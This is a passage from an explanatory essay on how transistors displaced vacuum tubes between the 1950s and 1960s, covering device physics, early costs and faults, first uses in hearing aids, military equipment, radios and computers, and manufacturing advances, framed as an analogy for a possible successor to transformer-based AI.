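# How transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and what that suggests about a successor to today's AI

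## What tubes and transistors are, and why the case bears on AI

A vacuum tube is a sealed device that controls the flow of electrons from a heated electrode through a vacuum. A transistor amplifies or switches current inside a solid semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper. In the 1930s and 1940s, radio, long-distance telephony, radar and the first electronic computers all depended on tubes. Between about 1950 and 1975, transistors took over most of that work, and most of the leading tube makers did not become leading transistor makers.

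Artificial intelligence now depends about as heavily on neural networks, particularly a design called the transformer, as electronics once did on vacuum tubes. Something may replace them. If so, would the change go as it did with tubes, one use at a time over a couple of decades, with the established firms mostly losing? And how much of what people know about building and controlling AI systems would be lost with the old methods? The comparison has to account for the fact that transistors replaced only some kinds of tubes, and that for years they were worse than tubes in several ways.

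### How the two devices amplify

The basic amplifying tube is the triode, which has three working electrodes. RCA's *Receiving Tube Manual* (1973), a handbook for engineers and repairmen, explains how it works. A small wire heats a metal sleeve, the cathode, to roughly 1,050 kelvin (about 780 °C), so that its oxide coating gives off electrons, which form a cloud around it. The anode, or "plate", carries a positive voltage that pulls the electrons across the vacuum. Between the two is the grid, a winding of fine wire so open that electrons pass through it almost freely. Making the grid's voltage more negative reduces the current to the anode by holding electrons back, and making it less negative increases the current. The grid draws almost no current, so a very weak signal can control the tube.

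Suppose a one-volt change on the grid changes the anode current by two milliamperes, and this current flows through a 10,000-ohm resistor. The voltage across the resistor then changes by 20 volts, producing a copy of the input twenty times as large. The power supply provides the added energy, and the signal only controls its flow.

A junction transistor does this job with no vacuum and no hot parts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* describes it as a sandwich of three semiconductor layers. Each layer contains traces of an impurity that either gives it spare electrons (n-type) or leaves it short of them (p-type). The vacant places in a p-type layer, called holes, move like positive charges. In an n-p-n transistor, the outer layers are the emitter and the collector, and the thin p-type layer between them is the base. A zone almost empty of charge carriers forms at each boundary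 and acts as a barrier. A small positive voltage on the base lowers the barrier at the emitter, and electrons flow into the base. Most of them cross it before meeting a hole, because the base is thin (about 25 micrometres in an early silicon transistor) and has few holes. The collector's positive voltage then draws them in.

The transistor's emitter corresponds to the tube's cathode, the base to the grid and the collector to the anode. The inventors also saw the transistor as a triode made of different materials, though at first they matched the parts differently. Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, found from the laboratory notebooks that Walter Brattain called the emitter the "grid point" and the collector the "plate point" three days after the first successful test. Five days later, his co-inventor John Bardeen likened the emitter to a cathode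 instead.

The two devices differ, however, in how their current depends on voltage. In a triode, the anode current grows roughly as (Vg + Va/μ)^1.5, where Vg and Va are the grid and anode voltages and μ is a number set by the spacing of the electrodes. In a junction transistor, the collector current grows exponentially with the base voltage, doubling about every 18 millivolts at room temperature. A transistor therefore responds to much smaller voltages, but it distorts all but the smallest signals unless the surrounding circuit corrects for the curve. Its behaviour also shifts with temperature. By contrast, a tube's characteristics depend mainly on the dimensions of its metal parts, which heat barely alters, according to *Tubes versus Semiconductors* in the textbook All About Circuits.

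### From the triode to the integrated circuit

The American inventor Lee de Forest added the grid to the tube in late 1906 but did not understand how it worked. According to White's *Audion and Vacuum-tube Receiver Development (1907-1916)*, de Forest insisted that the device needed some residual gas to operate, and his tubes were unreliable and short-lived. From 1912, better-trained engineers, among them Harold Arnold of the telephone company AT&T, found that a high vacuum worked best and turned the triode into a strong amplifier.

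The transistor came from the same company, AT&T. On 16 December 1947, at its Bell Telephone Laboratories, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain amplified a signal using two gold contacts pressed close together on a slab of germanium. The Computer History Museum's *1947* records the naming of this point-contact transistor and its announcement by Bell Labs on 30 June 1948. The device had almost no commercial success. Riordan and Hoddeson count only one firm, AT&T's own manufacturing arm, that seriously tried to make it in quantity.

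The junction transistor was the most important type. William Shockley, who led the group, conceived it in January 1948, but nobody could build a practical one until April 1950, when Morgan Sparks and Gordon Teal grew the layers inside a single crystal of germanium. Teal had argued for using single crystals, but most of his colleagues, including Shockley, were indifferent. According to the Computer History Museum's *1951*, the new type outperformed the best point-contact transistors about a year later, and Bell Labs announced it in July 1951.

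Germanium transistors stopped working above about 75 °C, and no circuit design could get around that. Morris Tanenbaum made a silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954, but the laboratory kept quiet about it. Texas Instruments, a much smaller firm that had hired Teal away from Bell Labs, made its own in April. At a conference in May, Teal dunked a germanium transistor from a working record player into hot oil, and the music stopped. When he repeated the test with a silicon transistor, the music kept playing. The Computer History Museum's *1954* gives working ranges of 0 to 70 °C for germanium devices and −55 to 125 °C for silicon ones.

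In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, several components made together on one piece of semiconductor. In 1959 Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor developed the planar process, a way to make many silicon transistors at once on a flat surface, and his colleague Robert Noyce worked out how to connect them on that surface. The Computer History Museum (2017) links Hoerni's invention to fears about the reliability of the Minuteman missile's guidance computer.

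The kind of transistor that eventually spread everywhere came about eleven years after the first transistor. The first one was therefore a poor basis for judging the technology.

### Where each device was better

The widest gap between tubes and transistors is in power, because a tube needs a heater. Bell Laboratories Record's *The Junction Transistor* (1951) reported a junction transistor that ran as an audio oscillator on 0.6 millionths of a watt, where an ordinary receiving tube needed a watt or more just to warm its cathode. The ratio is more than a million to one, but the source is the inventors' house magazine, and the example is its most flattering, an oscillator doing almost no useful work. The U.S. Navy training manual *Solid-State Devices and Power Supplies* (2012) gives a more ordinary comparison, in which a computer with over 4,000 solid-state devices may need no more than 20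 watts, while the same number of tubes would need several kilowatts. That is about 5 thousandths of a watt per transistor and a watt or so per tube, so the practical advantage was a factor of hundreds. Transistors also gave off less heat, so designers could pack them closely, and they worked as soon as the power came on.

According to the same manual, transistors cut weight by a factor of up to 100 and volume by a factor of up to 1,000. Tube makers also produced miniature tubes, which narrowed the gap in some uses.

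Early evidence on how long transistors last was thin. *The Transistor* (1948), an article in the trade magazine *Electronics*, gave an expected life of many thousands of hours, but this was inferred from the simple, sturdy construction of a device that had existed for nine months. The Navy later estimated that transistors last three to four times as long as ordinary tubes. There is a good physical reason for a difference, since a tube uses up the material that coats its cathode, as the audio firm Effectrode notes in its own list of tube drawbacks, and air can leak in. But not all tubes are short-lived. All About Circuits cites a radar tube that ran for 240,000 hours, which is more than 27 years.

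Tubes were better at handling high voltage. According to the Navy manual, they could work with over a thousand volts on the anode and handle thousands of watts, against about 200 volts and 100 watts for a transistor. Modern power semiconductors far exceed those transistor limits, but the figures are a fair guide to the period when transistors replaced tubes. The first transistors were weaker still. *Electronics* reported that the point-contact type had an output of 25 thousandths of a watt, an upper frequency of about 10 megahertz and appreciably more noise than a triode. The junction transistor solved the noise problem, but at first its upper frequency was even lower.

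Tubes were also more linear than transistors, meaning that their output followed the shape of the input more closely. John Atwood, an engineer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cool Sound of Tubes* (1998), says that triodes have lower overall distortion than transistors before any correction by feedback. Atwood designs tube amplifiers and the article's author worked for a tube manufacturer, so both may be biased toward tubes. But the claim fits the equations above, because a 1.5-power curve bends much less sharply than an exponential one.

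Tubes break when dropped, and Bell Laboratories Record reported that transistors withstood shock and vibration better than any known tube. However, tubes survive electrical surges that ruin transistors. Milbert Amplifiers' *Vacuum Tubes and Transistors Compared*, a seller's page adapted from the IEEE Spectrum article, lists tolerance of large overloads and voltage spikes among the tube's strengths. The Navy manual adds that heat, humidity and radiation usually cause more problems for semiconductors than for tubes.

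In the early 1950s, transistors were far smaller than vacuum tubes and used far less power, but tubes could deliver more output power, work at higher frequencies and tolerate more heat. The better choice depended on what the buyer needed.

### Receiving tubes and the rest

The word "tube" covers many devices. A 1958 RCA reference book lists power tubes, gas-filled switching tubes, phototubes, cathode-ray tubes, camera tubes and storage tubes, among others. Four groups matter for the history, and their outcomes differed.

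Receiving tubes were the small, mass-produced tubes that amplified and switched weak signals in radios, televisions and early computers. Transistors do the same job, and they replaced this kind of tube almost completely. By 1974, when the United States Tariff Commission published *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Mounts*, an inquiry into job losses at an RCA plant, semiconductors had displaced receiving tubes in computers, communications equipment, military electronics and most consumer products. Almost all new receiving tubes went into television sets.

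Power tubes drive radio transmitters and industrial equipment. They work on the same principle as the triode but at hundreds or thousands of watts, where tubes could run far hotter than any semiconductor. Transistors began replacing them late and still have not replaced them entirely.

Most microwave tubes have no control grid. In a klystron, as IEEE's *Electron Tubes* explains, the signal enters a metal cavity and speeds up some electrons in a passing beam while it slows others. The electrons form bunches, which give up their energy as an amplified signal in another cavity further along. The magnetron, which powers radar sets and industrial heating, can produce pulses of several megawatts, according to IEEE's *Vacuum Electronics*. No early transistor came close to that power. The market for microwave tubes is still nearly $1 billion, according to *TWTAs Still Dominate High Power and mmWave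 Applications* in the trade journal Microwave Journal.

Picture tubes used an electron beam to form an image on a glowing screen. A transistor does not produce an image, so it could not replace them. Flat panels, a different technology, replaced picture tubes decades later.

Nearly all the striking figures on the decline of vacuum tubes are for receiving tubes. In 1970, counts of klystrons or television picture tubes would have shown little sign that transistors were replacing tubes.

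### What would count as a comparable change in AI

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the data, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

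The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, calculates how relevant each piece of text in view is to every other, then combines information from those pieces according to their relevance. A large language model is a very large neural network, usually a transformer, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

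These definitions nest, and a replacement could happen at any level. Engineers might replace attention in some layers and keep the rest, which is called a hybrid model. Another network design might replace the transformer while training stayed much the same. Or a method that does not train layered networks in this way might replace deep learning itself. That would replace a whole method rather than one component, and would presumably make far more knowledge obsolete than replacing attention would.

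Transistors could fill the tubes' places in a familiar circuit plan, but they could not be plugged into tube sockets. When Bell Labs introduced the transistor in 1948, it demonstrated a radio with no tubes. *Electronics* listed the radio's stages as a radio-frequency amplifier, a local oscillator, a mixer, three intermediate-frequency stages, a detector and four audio stages. This was the ordinary plan of a tube radio of the time, with eleven transistors in the amplifying positions. Designers had to rework the connections between stages because a transistor's input impedance (the opposition it offers to a signal current) was low and its output impedance was about a hundred times higher, the opposite of the arrangement in a tube.

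When transistors replaced tubes, radio designers had to work with a new component but kept their profession. Tube makers lost their method, because they knew how to coat cathodes, wind grids and pump the air out of glass bulbs, and a transistor has none of these parts. Similarly, a company that builds a product on someone else's language model might hardly notice if the model stopped being a transformer, while a researcher who has spent years studying attention would notice at once. "Successor" can mean a method that takes over most of the work from transformers, or one that takes it over from deep learning. A forecast about how fast a successor would spread, or what it would make obsolete, is unclear unless it specifies which.

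## Why the first buyers accepted a worse device

A vacuum tube cost 33 cents wholesale in 1955, according to Gernsback's *Transistor Trends* (1958). That year American factories sold about 3.6 million transistors for $12.25 million, or $3.36 each, according to the trade count in Dukat's *The Transistor in Industry* (1956). That average includes expensive military types, but makers of portable radios also paid several times the price of a tube for each transistor. Transistors also delivered less power than tubes and varied more from one unit to the next.

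### The faults of early transistors

Early transistors cost more than expected. In 1948, *The Transistor*, an article in *Electronics*, predicted that a transistor would cost no more to make than a germanium diode, which equipment makers bought in bulk for 53 cents. It also predicted that transistors would become cheaper than tubes because they didn't need the air pumped out. Five years later, hearing-aid makers were paying more than $8 for each transistor. Gernsback says this was partly because manufacturers at first rejected over 80% of the transistors they assembled. The price of each good transistor therefore had to cover the materials and labour for more than five.

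The rejects came from variation that engineers could not yet control. *Present Status of Transistor Development* (1952), a Bell Labs review, lists three troubles with the first devices: units meant to be alike differed considerably, the properties of too many units changed suddenly and inexplicably with time and temperature, and engineers struggled to design a transistor with the characteristics that a particular circuit needed. Control had improved somewhat by October 1952, when B. N. Slade, an engineer in RCA's tube department, wrote in Radio & Television News' *Survey of Transistor Development* (1952) that makers could hold properties such as gain and resistance to within 25% either way. Two transistors of the same type could still differ in these properties by a factor of 1.67 (1.25 divided by 0.75).

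Slade also gave limits on power and frequency. Most point-contact transistors could get rid of no more than 200 milliwatts of heat, which in practice limited their output to 30 to 40 milliwatts, while a car radio needs about 3 watts. A transistor whose current gain held up to 10 megahertz might stop giving useful power gain at 4 megahertz or lower. Germanium transistors were vulnerable to damp as well as heat, and an unprotected one could fail within hours in humid air.

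Noise was the first of these faults to disappear, at least at audio frequencies. Dukat, who managed transistor products at Raytheon, described a record-player preamplifier whose signal-to-noise ratio was 6 decibels better than a typical tube's, or about four times as high in terms of power. His job gave him an incentive to choose a flattering example.

### The buyer's sum

Someone choosing a component for a piece of equipment has more to compare than two prices. Over the life of the equipment, each tube or transistor costs roughly

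p + w(te + k) + vs + (t/L)f

Here p is the price of the device and w is the power it draws, in watts. The equipment runs for t hours, and e is the price of a watt-hour, so wte is the energy bill. Removing one watt of heat costs k. The device and its supporting parts take up volume v, and s is the value of a unit of space. If a device lasts L hours on average, t/L is the expected number of failures, and f is the cost of each failure, including the downtime it causes.

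The formula is a simplification, and probably few buyers wrote down anything like it. But it separates the properties of the device (p, w, v and L) from those of the use (t, e, k, s and f). In the early 1950s the tube had a much lower p, while the transistor had a much lower w and usually a lower v. Nobody yet knew L for transistors. The outcome therefore depended on how much power, cooling, space and failure cost in a particular use, and those costs varied enormously between uses. The comparison mattered only if the transistor could reach the frequency and survive the temperature that the use required.

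A five-tube radio in a living room runs on wall power. If each tube uses 0.6 watts to heat its cathode, a thousand hours of listening take 3 kilowatt-hours, which cost a household a few cents. The cabinet has room to spare and cools itself. Saving power, space and heat in such a radio would not justify paying an extra $3 per device.

In a jet fighter, however, the same calculation favored transistors. The transistors for its radar and navigation aids cost ten times as much as tubes, according to TIME's *Business* (1956), but they needed no cooling. That saved some $50,000 in the extra engine power and airframe needed to carry the cooling apparatus, and took 1,500 pounds off the aircraft. If tubes cost $1 each and transistors $10, that saving would cover the price difference on more than 5,500 transistors.

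### Why the number of devices matters

Tube failures are a bigger problem in larger equipment. Suppose that tubes last 100,000 hours on average, that each is equally likely to fail in any hour, and that one failure stops the equipment. The chance of a stoppage in a given hour is then proportional to the number of tubes, so the average time between stoppages is 100,000 hours divided by that number. A radio with 5 tubes fails about every 20,000 hours, which is more than 18 years at three hours a day. A computer with 18,000 of the same tubes fails about every 5.6 hours.

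Real tubes fail at a higher rate when new or worn out, and engineers can make them last longer by running them gently. The division by n still holds approximately, and it explains why the same tube could satisfy a radio owner and be a daily nuisance to a computer operator. Each failure is also more disruptive in a computer, because one faulty tube stops the whole machine while someone looks for it.

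Heater power also grows in proportion to the number of tubes. *Who killed the vacuum tube* (lcamtuf, 2022) puts the heating requirement of even the smallest tubes at around 0.6 watts. The tiny battery tubes in hearing aids probably needed less, but the figure is adequate for mains-powered equipment. At that rate, five tubes use 3 watts for heating alone, and 18,000 use 10.8 kilowatts. The operator pays both for that power and for removing the heat from the room.

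The more parts a machine has, the more likely it is that one will fail, whatever the parts are made of. A computer built from thousands of unreliable transistors would therefore be worse than one built from thousands of decent tubes. Computers had the most to gain from good transistors, but they were also among the uses least able to tolerate poor ones.

### Hearing aids

In 1948, *Electronics* named hearing aids, personal radios and large computers as natural uses for the transistor. Hearing aids came first. They needed only two or three amplifying devices, working at speech frequencies and delivering a tiny output to an earphone, so even a poor transistor was good enough.

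Hearing-aid makers also had unusual reasons to want the transistor. The stigma attached to deafness had led them to pursue small, inconspicuous devices since the nineteenth century (Mills, 2011, *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization*). Hearing aids were also expensive and had generous margins. Eugene McDonald, the president of the radio maker Zenith, spent nearly $200 on one in 1943 and later learned that the same parts cost a tenth as much in radios. Three transistors at $8 each came to $24, about a tenth of the price of a good aid, so their high price made little difference to the total.

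Raytheon, which made 95% of the amplifying tubes for hearing aids, opened a production line for point-contact transistors in 1948. AT&T charged no royalties on transistors used in hearing aids. But Raytheon's customers sent most of the devices straight back, because a slight knock ruined them. RCA's laboratory samples, set in solid resin, survived impacts of 1,900 times the force of gravity, but they were evidently a poor guide to how durable production devices would be.

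The junction transistor had no delicate contacts that could shift. Once Raytheon could make it, the company's Norman Krim visited about a dozen of the largest hearing-aid firms and took $3 million in orders in two weeks. Sonotone put the first transistor hearing aid on sale for $229.50 on 29 December 1952. The Computer History Museum's *Amplifying History* calls this hearing aid the first commercial product to use transistors.

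Only one of the Sonotone's three amplifying devices was a transistor; the other two were still miniature tubes. TIME's *Science* reported the maker's claim of double the power of comparable aids at half the operating cost, and described the saving in current as more important than the transistor's small size. A transistor has no filament, so it does not need a separate battery to heat one. Consistent with this reading, Mills quotes a caution from the historians Braun and Macdonald that hearing aids had shrunk much more between 1938 and 1945, with tubes, than they did in the next eight years. In the buyer's sum, the early gain came mainly from w, which is multiplied by the very high price of energy from a small battery.

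A rival firm, Maico, had been testing a hearing aid with three transistors and no tubes. According to the Hearing Aid Museum's *Maico Model O "Transist-Ear" Transistor (Body) Hearing Aid*, Maico broke off the tests when Sonotone reached the market first, and released its product in early January 1953. By April, Zenith had concluded that its own transistor aids failed within weeks because moisture from the wearer's body ruined the transistors. Americans nevertheless bought 200,000 transistor hearing aids that year.

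Transistors' share of hearing aids rose from nothing in December 1952 to the 99% that TIME reported in March 1956, while transistors still cost several times as much as tubes. Mills cites a *Fortune* article for a faster changeover of just 18 months, which looks too short. The Computer History Museum's *1952* dates *Fortune*'s "Year of the Transistor" article to March 1953, less than three months after the Sonotone appeared, so the figure must have been partly a forecast. In December 1954, Telex was still launching an aid with two tubes and one transistor.

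### Military equipment

Military buyers were already buying transistors before hearing aids had proved the device. When the Sonotone hearing aid appeared, TIME explained that the public had had little chance to try transistors because they were hard to make and the armed forces wanted so many.

In aircraft and missiles, every cost except the price of the device favoured the transistor. Power, cooling, space and weight were all expensive, and a failure could end the mission. The Air Force's TRADIC computer, which Bell Labs built in 1954, had about 700 point-contact transistors and over 10,000 germanium diodes (devices that pass current in one direction only) and ran on less than 100 watts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. The heaters alone in 700 small tubes would have used 420 watts. A lighter version later flew in a C-131 aircraft, where it replaced an analog computer for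 navigation and bombing.

Military equipment often had to work at temperatures that germanium transistors could not withstand. Silicon transistors could, but they cost more than any radio maker would have paid. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) records that in 1957, three years after silicon transistors came on the market, they cost an average of $17.81, compared with $1.85 for germanium ones. The paper names the military as the most important user of silicon transistors.

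### Portable and car radios

Transistors suitable for radios took longer to arrive than those for hearing aids because they had to work at higher frequencies. Most of a radio's amplification takes place at 455 kilohertz, far above the frequencies of speech. Dukat's rule of thumb was that a transistor gives gains comparable to a tube's only up to about a fifth of the frequency at which its current gain begins to fall off. The 455-kilohertz stages therefore needed a transistor rated for at least 2 to 2.5 megahertz, and the stage that receives the broadcast signal needed one rated for about 8 megahertz.

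The first commercial transistor radio, the Regency TR-1, used transistors from Texas Instruments and went on sale in late 1954, nearly two years after the Sonotone hearing aid. According to Mills, William Shockley studied the gap between hearing aids and portable radios to forecast how fast transistors would spread, and he estimated how long transistors lasted from how often hearing-aid wearers replaced them.

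Portable radios also ran on batteries, so the power used by tube heaters was a drawback, though a less serious one than in hearing aids. Portables also had more amplifying devices and sold for much less, which made the price of each device harder to absorb. Sony began selling a transistor radio in the United States in 1955 for $29.95, according to the Computer History Museum, but Gernsback wrote in 1958 that transistor sets were still luxuries and cost almost twice as much as comparable tube sets. He blamed the tedious assembly of miniature parts as well as the price of the parts themselves.

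People bought transistor radios because they valued a small radio that ran for a long time on its batteries more than a cheaper one that had to be plugged in. In 1947 American manufacturers sold nearly ten standard home radios for every portable. By early 1956, TIME reported, the ratio was close to two to one. But the transistor was still a minor product in the electronics industry as a whole. In 1955, 3.6 million transistors were sold, compared with about 250 million tubes a year for new entertainment equipment alone.

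Car radios show this trade-off within a single set. Ordinary tubes needed a higher voltage than a car battery supplies, so the radio contained a vibrator, a mechanical switch that chopped the battery's current so that a transformer could raise the voltage. Vibrators were bulky and wore out. Transistors could run directly from the battery, but a radio made entirely of them cost too much. The designer cared how much space and current the radio used, but as Dukat observed, the motorist did not. Designers therefore built a hybrid, using special 12-volt tubes for the early stages and one power transistor to drive the loudspeaker. This eliminated the vibrator without adding much to the price. By March 1956 transistor car radios were standard on the Chevrolet Corvette and optional on Chryslers.

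Transistors replaced tubes in television sets much later, because the sets ran on mains power and their picture circuits needed voltages and frequencies that no affordable transistor could handle.

### Computers

Semiconductor diodes entered computers before transistors did. SEAC, an American government computer from 1950, had 10,500 germanium diodes and only 747 tubes. The diodes did much of the logic, but diodes cannot amplify signals, so the machine still needed tubes.

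On 16 November 1953, Richard Grimsdale and Douglas Webb, working under Tom Kilburn at Manchester University, demonstrated a prototype computer with 92 point-contact transistors and 550 diodes. A larger version followed in 1955. The Computer History Museum says it had 250 junction transistors, while History of Information's *Manchester's Experimental Transistor Computer* lists 200 point-contact transistors and 1,300 diodes. According to the second account, the machine used only 150 watts but ran for an average of 1.5 hours between errors.

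If every error came from one of the 1,500 semiconductor devices, each device went wrong on average once in 2,250 hours, or about three months of continuous running. Some errors probably had other causes, and a passing error is less serious than a dead component. Still, a machine with ten times as many parts of that quality would have averaged nine minutes between errors. Early transistors used far less power than tubes but were not yet reliable enough.

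Price was a second barrier. At the $8 that hearing-aid makers paid in 1953, 18,000 transistors would have cost $144,000, against about $6,000 for the same number of tubes at 33 cents each. (A transistor computer might have needed a different number of devices, but not different enough to close that gap.) Speed was a third barrier. A group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did not have its TX-0 running at 5 megahertz until April 1956, using fast switching transistors from Philco. That same year, the British company Metropolitan-Vickers began to use a commercial version of the Manchester machine, but it built only six and kept them for its own work.

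Commercial transistor computers arrived in the late 1950s, when manufacturers could supply good transistors in quantity and at lower prices. According to the University of Auckland, Philco's was the first on the market. Other computer makers quickly followed, and some redesigned tube machines to use transistors, as IBM did with its 7090. Philco and RCA were both advertising transistor computers in 1958, and by 1960 all new designs used transistors throughout.

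By then the count effect favoured the transistor. TIME's *Business* noted in 1958 that a modern computer might have 25,000 tubes. On the assumptions above, a tube would fail every four hours. The article also quoted reliability of 99.9% for semiconductors against 80 to 95% for tubes, but these percentages mean little without a time period. Computer makers' spending is better evidence. General Transistor, a firm founded in 1954 with $105,000 to specialise in transistors for computers, had sales of $1.1 million in 1956 and expected $5.5 million in 1958.

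### Who paid for the early transistors

The best breakdown of what American transistors went into is Dodson's for 1963, which Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce.

| Buyers | Value ($ million) | Share | Largest uses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 119.2 | 47.2% | Space 33.0, aircraft 22.8, missiles 20.3, communications 16.8 |
| Industrial | 92.3 | 36.6% | Computers 41.6, communications 16.0, test and measuring equipment 11.7 |
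| Consumer | 40.8 | 16.2% | Car radios 20.6, portable radios 12.6, organs and hearing aids 7.3, television 0.3 |

Computers alone took slightly more than all consumer goods. Television, the biggest product in consumer electronics, took about 0.1 percent. Langlois and Steinmueller warn that Dodson probably underestimated total sales, since a government count for the same year is about $60 million higher, and the missing sales could change the shares. The table's shares are also based on dollar sales, which gives more weight to buyers of expensive types.

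These figures don't fit well with a common account in which the transistor was a poor device that got its start in cheap consumer goods while serious buyers stayed with tubes. It is true that the first commercial product was a consumer one and that consumers took most of the devices. According to TIME, military and industrial buyers accounted for only a third of the semiconductors made in 1958, but for two-thirds of the money, which implies that they paid four times as much per device as everyone else. Langlois and Steinmueller give the same ratio, from a different source, for military and civilian transistor prices between 1955 and 1959.

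The government's own purchases fit this pattern. It bought between 36 and 39% of American semiconductor output by value from 1955 to 1958, and 45 to 48% in 1959 and 1960. The only figure for 1952 to 1954 is an estimate of about half. If the fourfold price difference held for all semiconductors, a 38% share of the money would have bought only about 13% of the devices. Judged by the number sold, transistors would have looked like a consumer product with a small military sideline, even though manufacturers relied heavily on sales to the government, quite apart from the research it paid for.

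The consumer goods were expensive too. People who bought a $229.50 hearing aid or a radio at twice the usual price were willing to pay extra for something that tubes did badly. Like the Air Force, hearing-aid wearers cared a lot about saving power and space, and the transistor's cost was small compared with what they were already spending.

The common account fits Japan much better. According to TIME's *Business Abroad*, Sony founder Masaru Ibuka targeted consumers while many American firms concentrated on military and industrial work, and about a hundred competitors followed him into miniature radios. Japanese factories made 11,600 transistors in 1954 and 27 million in 1958. TIME expected them to pass 80 million in 1959, 70% more than American factories made in 1958. American rivals called these transistors "cheap and dirty", meaning good enough for a radio but not for a missile, though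 American engineers rated the good ones equal to their own. The United States imported 2.3 million Japanese radios in 1958. Tables of American output like Dodson's presumably omit the transistors inside them, and so understate the share of early world demand that came from people who wanted portable radios.

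## How transistors became cheap and reliable

Hearing-aid makers paid $8 for a transistor in 1953. By 1965 the average germanium transistor cost 50 cents and the average silicon one 86 cents, and both were far better than the 1953 device. Manufacturers achieved this by changing how they made transistors about half a dozen times, usually to get rid of a particular fault. Each change made some recently learned skill useless.

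### From metal points to flat wafers

The grown-junction transistor eliminated the fragile metal contacts of the point-contact type. According to the Computer History Museum's *IC at fifty* (2009), Morgan Sparks and Gordon Teal formed its three layers by dropping a pellet of p-type impurity, then one of n-type, into molten germanium as they drew a crystal out of it.

The new type soon made much of what the industry had just learned about production obsolete. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, notes that Bell Labs' 1952 course on making transistors concentrated on the older point-contact type. The firms attending had each paid $25,000 for a licence.

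Differences between supposedly identical transistors came partly from stray impurities. Around 1951 William Pfann of Bell Labs passed a tube of germanium through a series of heating coils. Narrow molten zones moved along the germanium and swept the impurities to the ends, which could reduce them to one part in ten billion. Silicon was harder to purify because it melts at 1,415 °C, compared with 937 °C for germanium, and reacts with almost any container. Pfann's colleague Henry Theurer clamped a silicon rod upright and melted a short stretch at a time, so that surface tension held the liquid in place without a container.

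Grown junctions were awkward to wire, because a worker had to find the thin base inside a bar of crystal and attach a lead to it. General Electric and RCA avoided this in 1951 with the alloy-junction transistor. Its base was a germanium chip, and workers fused a bead of metal, commonly indium, to each side to form the emitter and the collector. Much of the germanium transistor industry switched to alloying, though Texas Instruments still used grown junctions for its first silicon transistors. But workers had to make alloy transistors one at a time, and the base between the beads, at about 25 micrometres, was too thick for high frequencies.

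The thickness matters because electrons move randomly across the base, so the time they take grows with the square of the distance. Calvin Fuller of Bell Labs made much thinner layers by exposing germanium, and later silicon, to a hot gas containing the impurity, which diffused into the surface. He could control the depth to within a micrometre by adjusting the time and temperature. In late 1954 his colleague Charles Lee used diffusion to make transistors with a base one micrometre thick. They worked at up to 170 megahertz, about ten times the limit of earlier devices, which made alloying obsolete for high-frequency transistors.

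Researchers at Bell Labs then discovered by accident how to control where the impurities went. In 1955 the hydrogen in Carl Frosch's diffusion furnace briefly caught fire, producing water vapour that covered his silicon wafers with a glassy layer of silicon dioxide. Frosch and his technician Lincoln Derick found that this oxide blocks some impurities, including boron and phosphorus. They could etch small holes in it to choose which parts of the silicon the impurities reached. Other Bell engineers adapted photographic methods from printed circuit boards to define the holes. At Fairchild, Jay Last and Robert Noyce built a camera for this work from three lenses they bought in a San Francisco camera store. The camera allowed the company to make hundreds of identical transistors on one wafer.

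Fairchild's first product was the mesa transistor, a tiny plateau of silicon with the junctions between its layers exposed at the edges. In 1958 IBM bought the first hundred, at $150 each, for a bomber's computer. Some mesa transistors soon began to fail. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* recounts that a technician traced the failures to dust and specks of solder inside the metal cans, which electric fields pulled onto the exposed junctions. As a stopgap, Fairchild had workers tap each can with a pencil eraser and discard any transistor that failed.

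Jean Hoerni had written down a better solution in December 1957. Manufacturers normally stripped the oxide off after diffusion because they thought it was contaminated. Hoerni proposed leaving it in place. Impurities that enter through a hole in the oxide spread sideways as well as downward, so the junctions meet the surface just beyond the edge of the hole, where the oxide covers them from the start. This planar process required a fourth mask when Fairchild's camera could handle only three, and the company was busy getting its first product out, so Hoerni did not demonstrate a working planar transistor until March 1959. Its leakage, the small current that flows when a transistor should be off, was as little as 1% of a mesa transistor's.

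At first, only a few planar transistors in every hundred worked. The cost of each good transistor is roughly

C/(Ny) + a

where C is the cost of processing a wafer, N is the number of transistors on it, y is the share that work and a is the cost of packaging and testing each one. Suppose that a wafer costs $100 to process and holds 500 transistors. If 5% work, each good one carries $4 of wafer cost; if 50% work, it carries 40 cents. A factory could therefore cut its costs tenfold just by curing defects, such as pinholes in the oxide, without changing the design of the transistor at all.

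Fairchild sold its first planar transistor in April 1960 and decided a few months later to make only planar transistors. It also licensed the process, and IEEE Spectrum reports that its competitors either adopted it or left the industry. But reliability problems continued. The Computer History Museum's *1959* lists several from the 1960s, including "purple plague", which attacked gold connecting wires, and the migration of metal in aluminium strips as current flowed through them.

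Once individual transistors were fairly reliable, the connections between them became a weak point. Jack Kilby's integrated circuit of 1958 joined its components with fine gold wires, which was impractical for mass production. Noyce's version used the planar oxide as insulation and ran aluminium strips over it, so one process made both the components and their connections. Fairchild had working circuits of this kind in May 1960.

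Integrated circuits were expensive at first. In March 1960 Texas Instruments charged $450 for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit. Fairchild's flip-flop contained four transistors, which would have cost about $45 separately at that year's average price for silicon transistors. Buyers were paying mainly for smaller size and fewer hand-made connections. Integrated circuits eventually replaced most separately packaged transistors in computers and eliminated the work of wiring them together.

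### Prices from 1957 to 1965

Langlois and Steinmueller's figures for American transistors separate germanium from silicon. In the table, sales are output multiplied by average price.

| Year | Germanium: million units | Average price | Sales ($ million) | Silicon: million units | Average price | Sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27.7 | $1.85 | 51 | 1.0 | $17.81 | 18 |
| 1958 | 45.0 | $1.79 | 81 | 2.1 | $15.57 | 33 |
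| 1959 | 77.5 | $1.96 | 152 | 4.8 | $14.53 | 70 |
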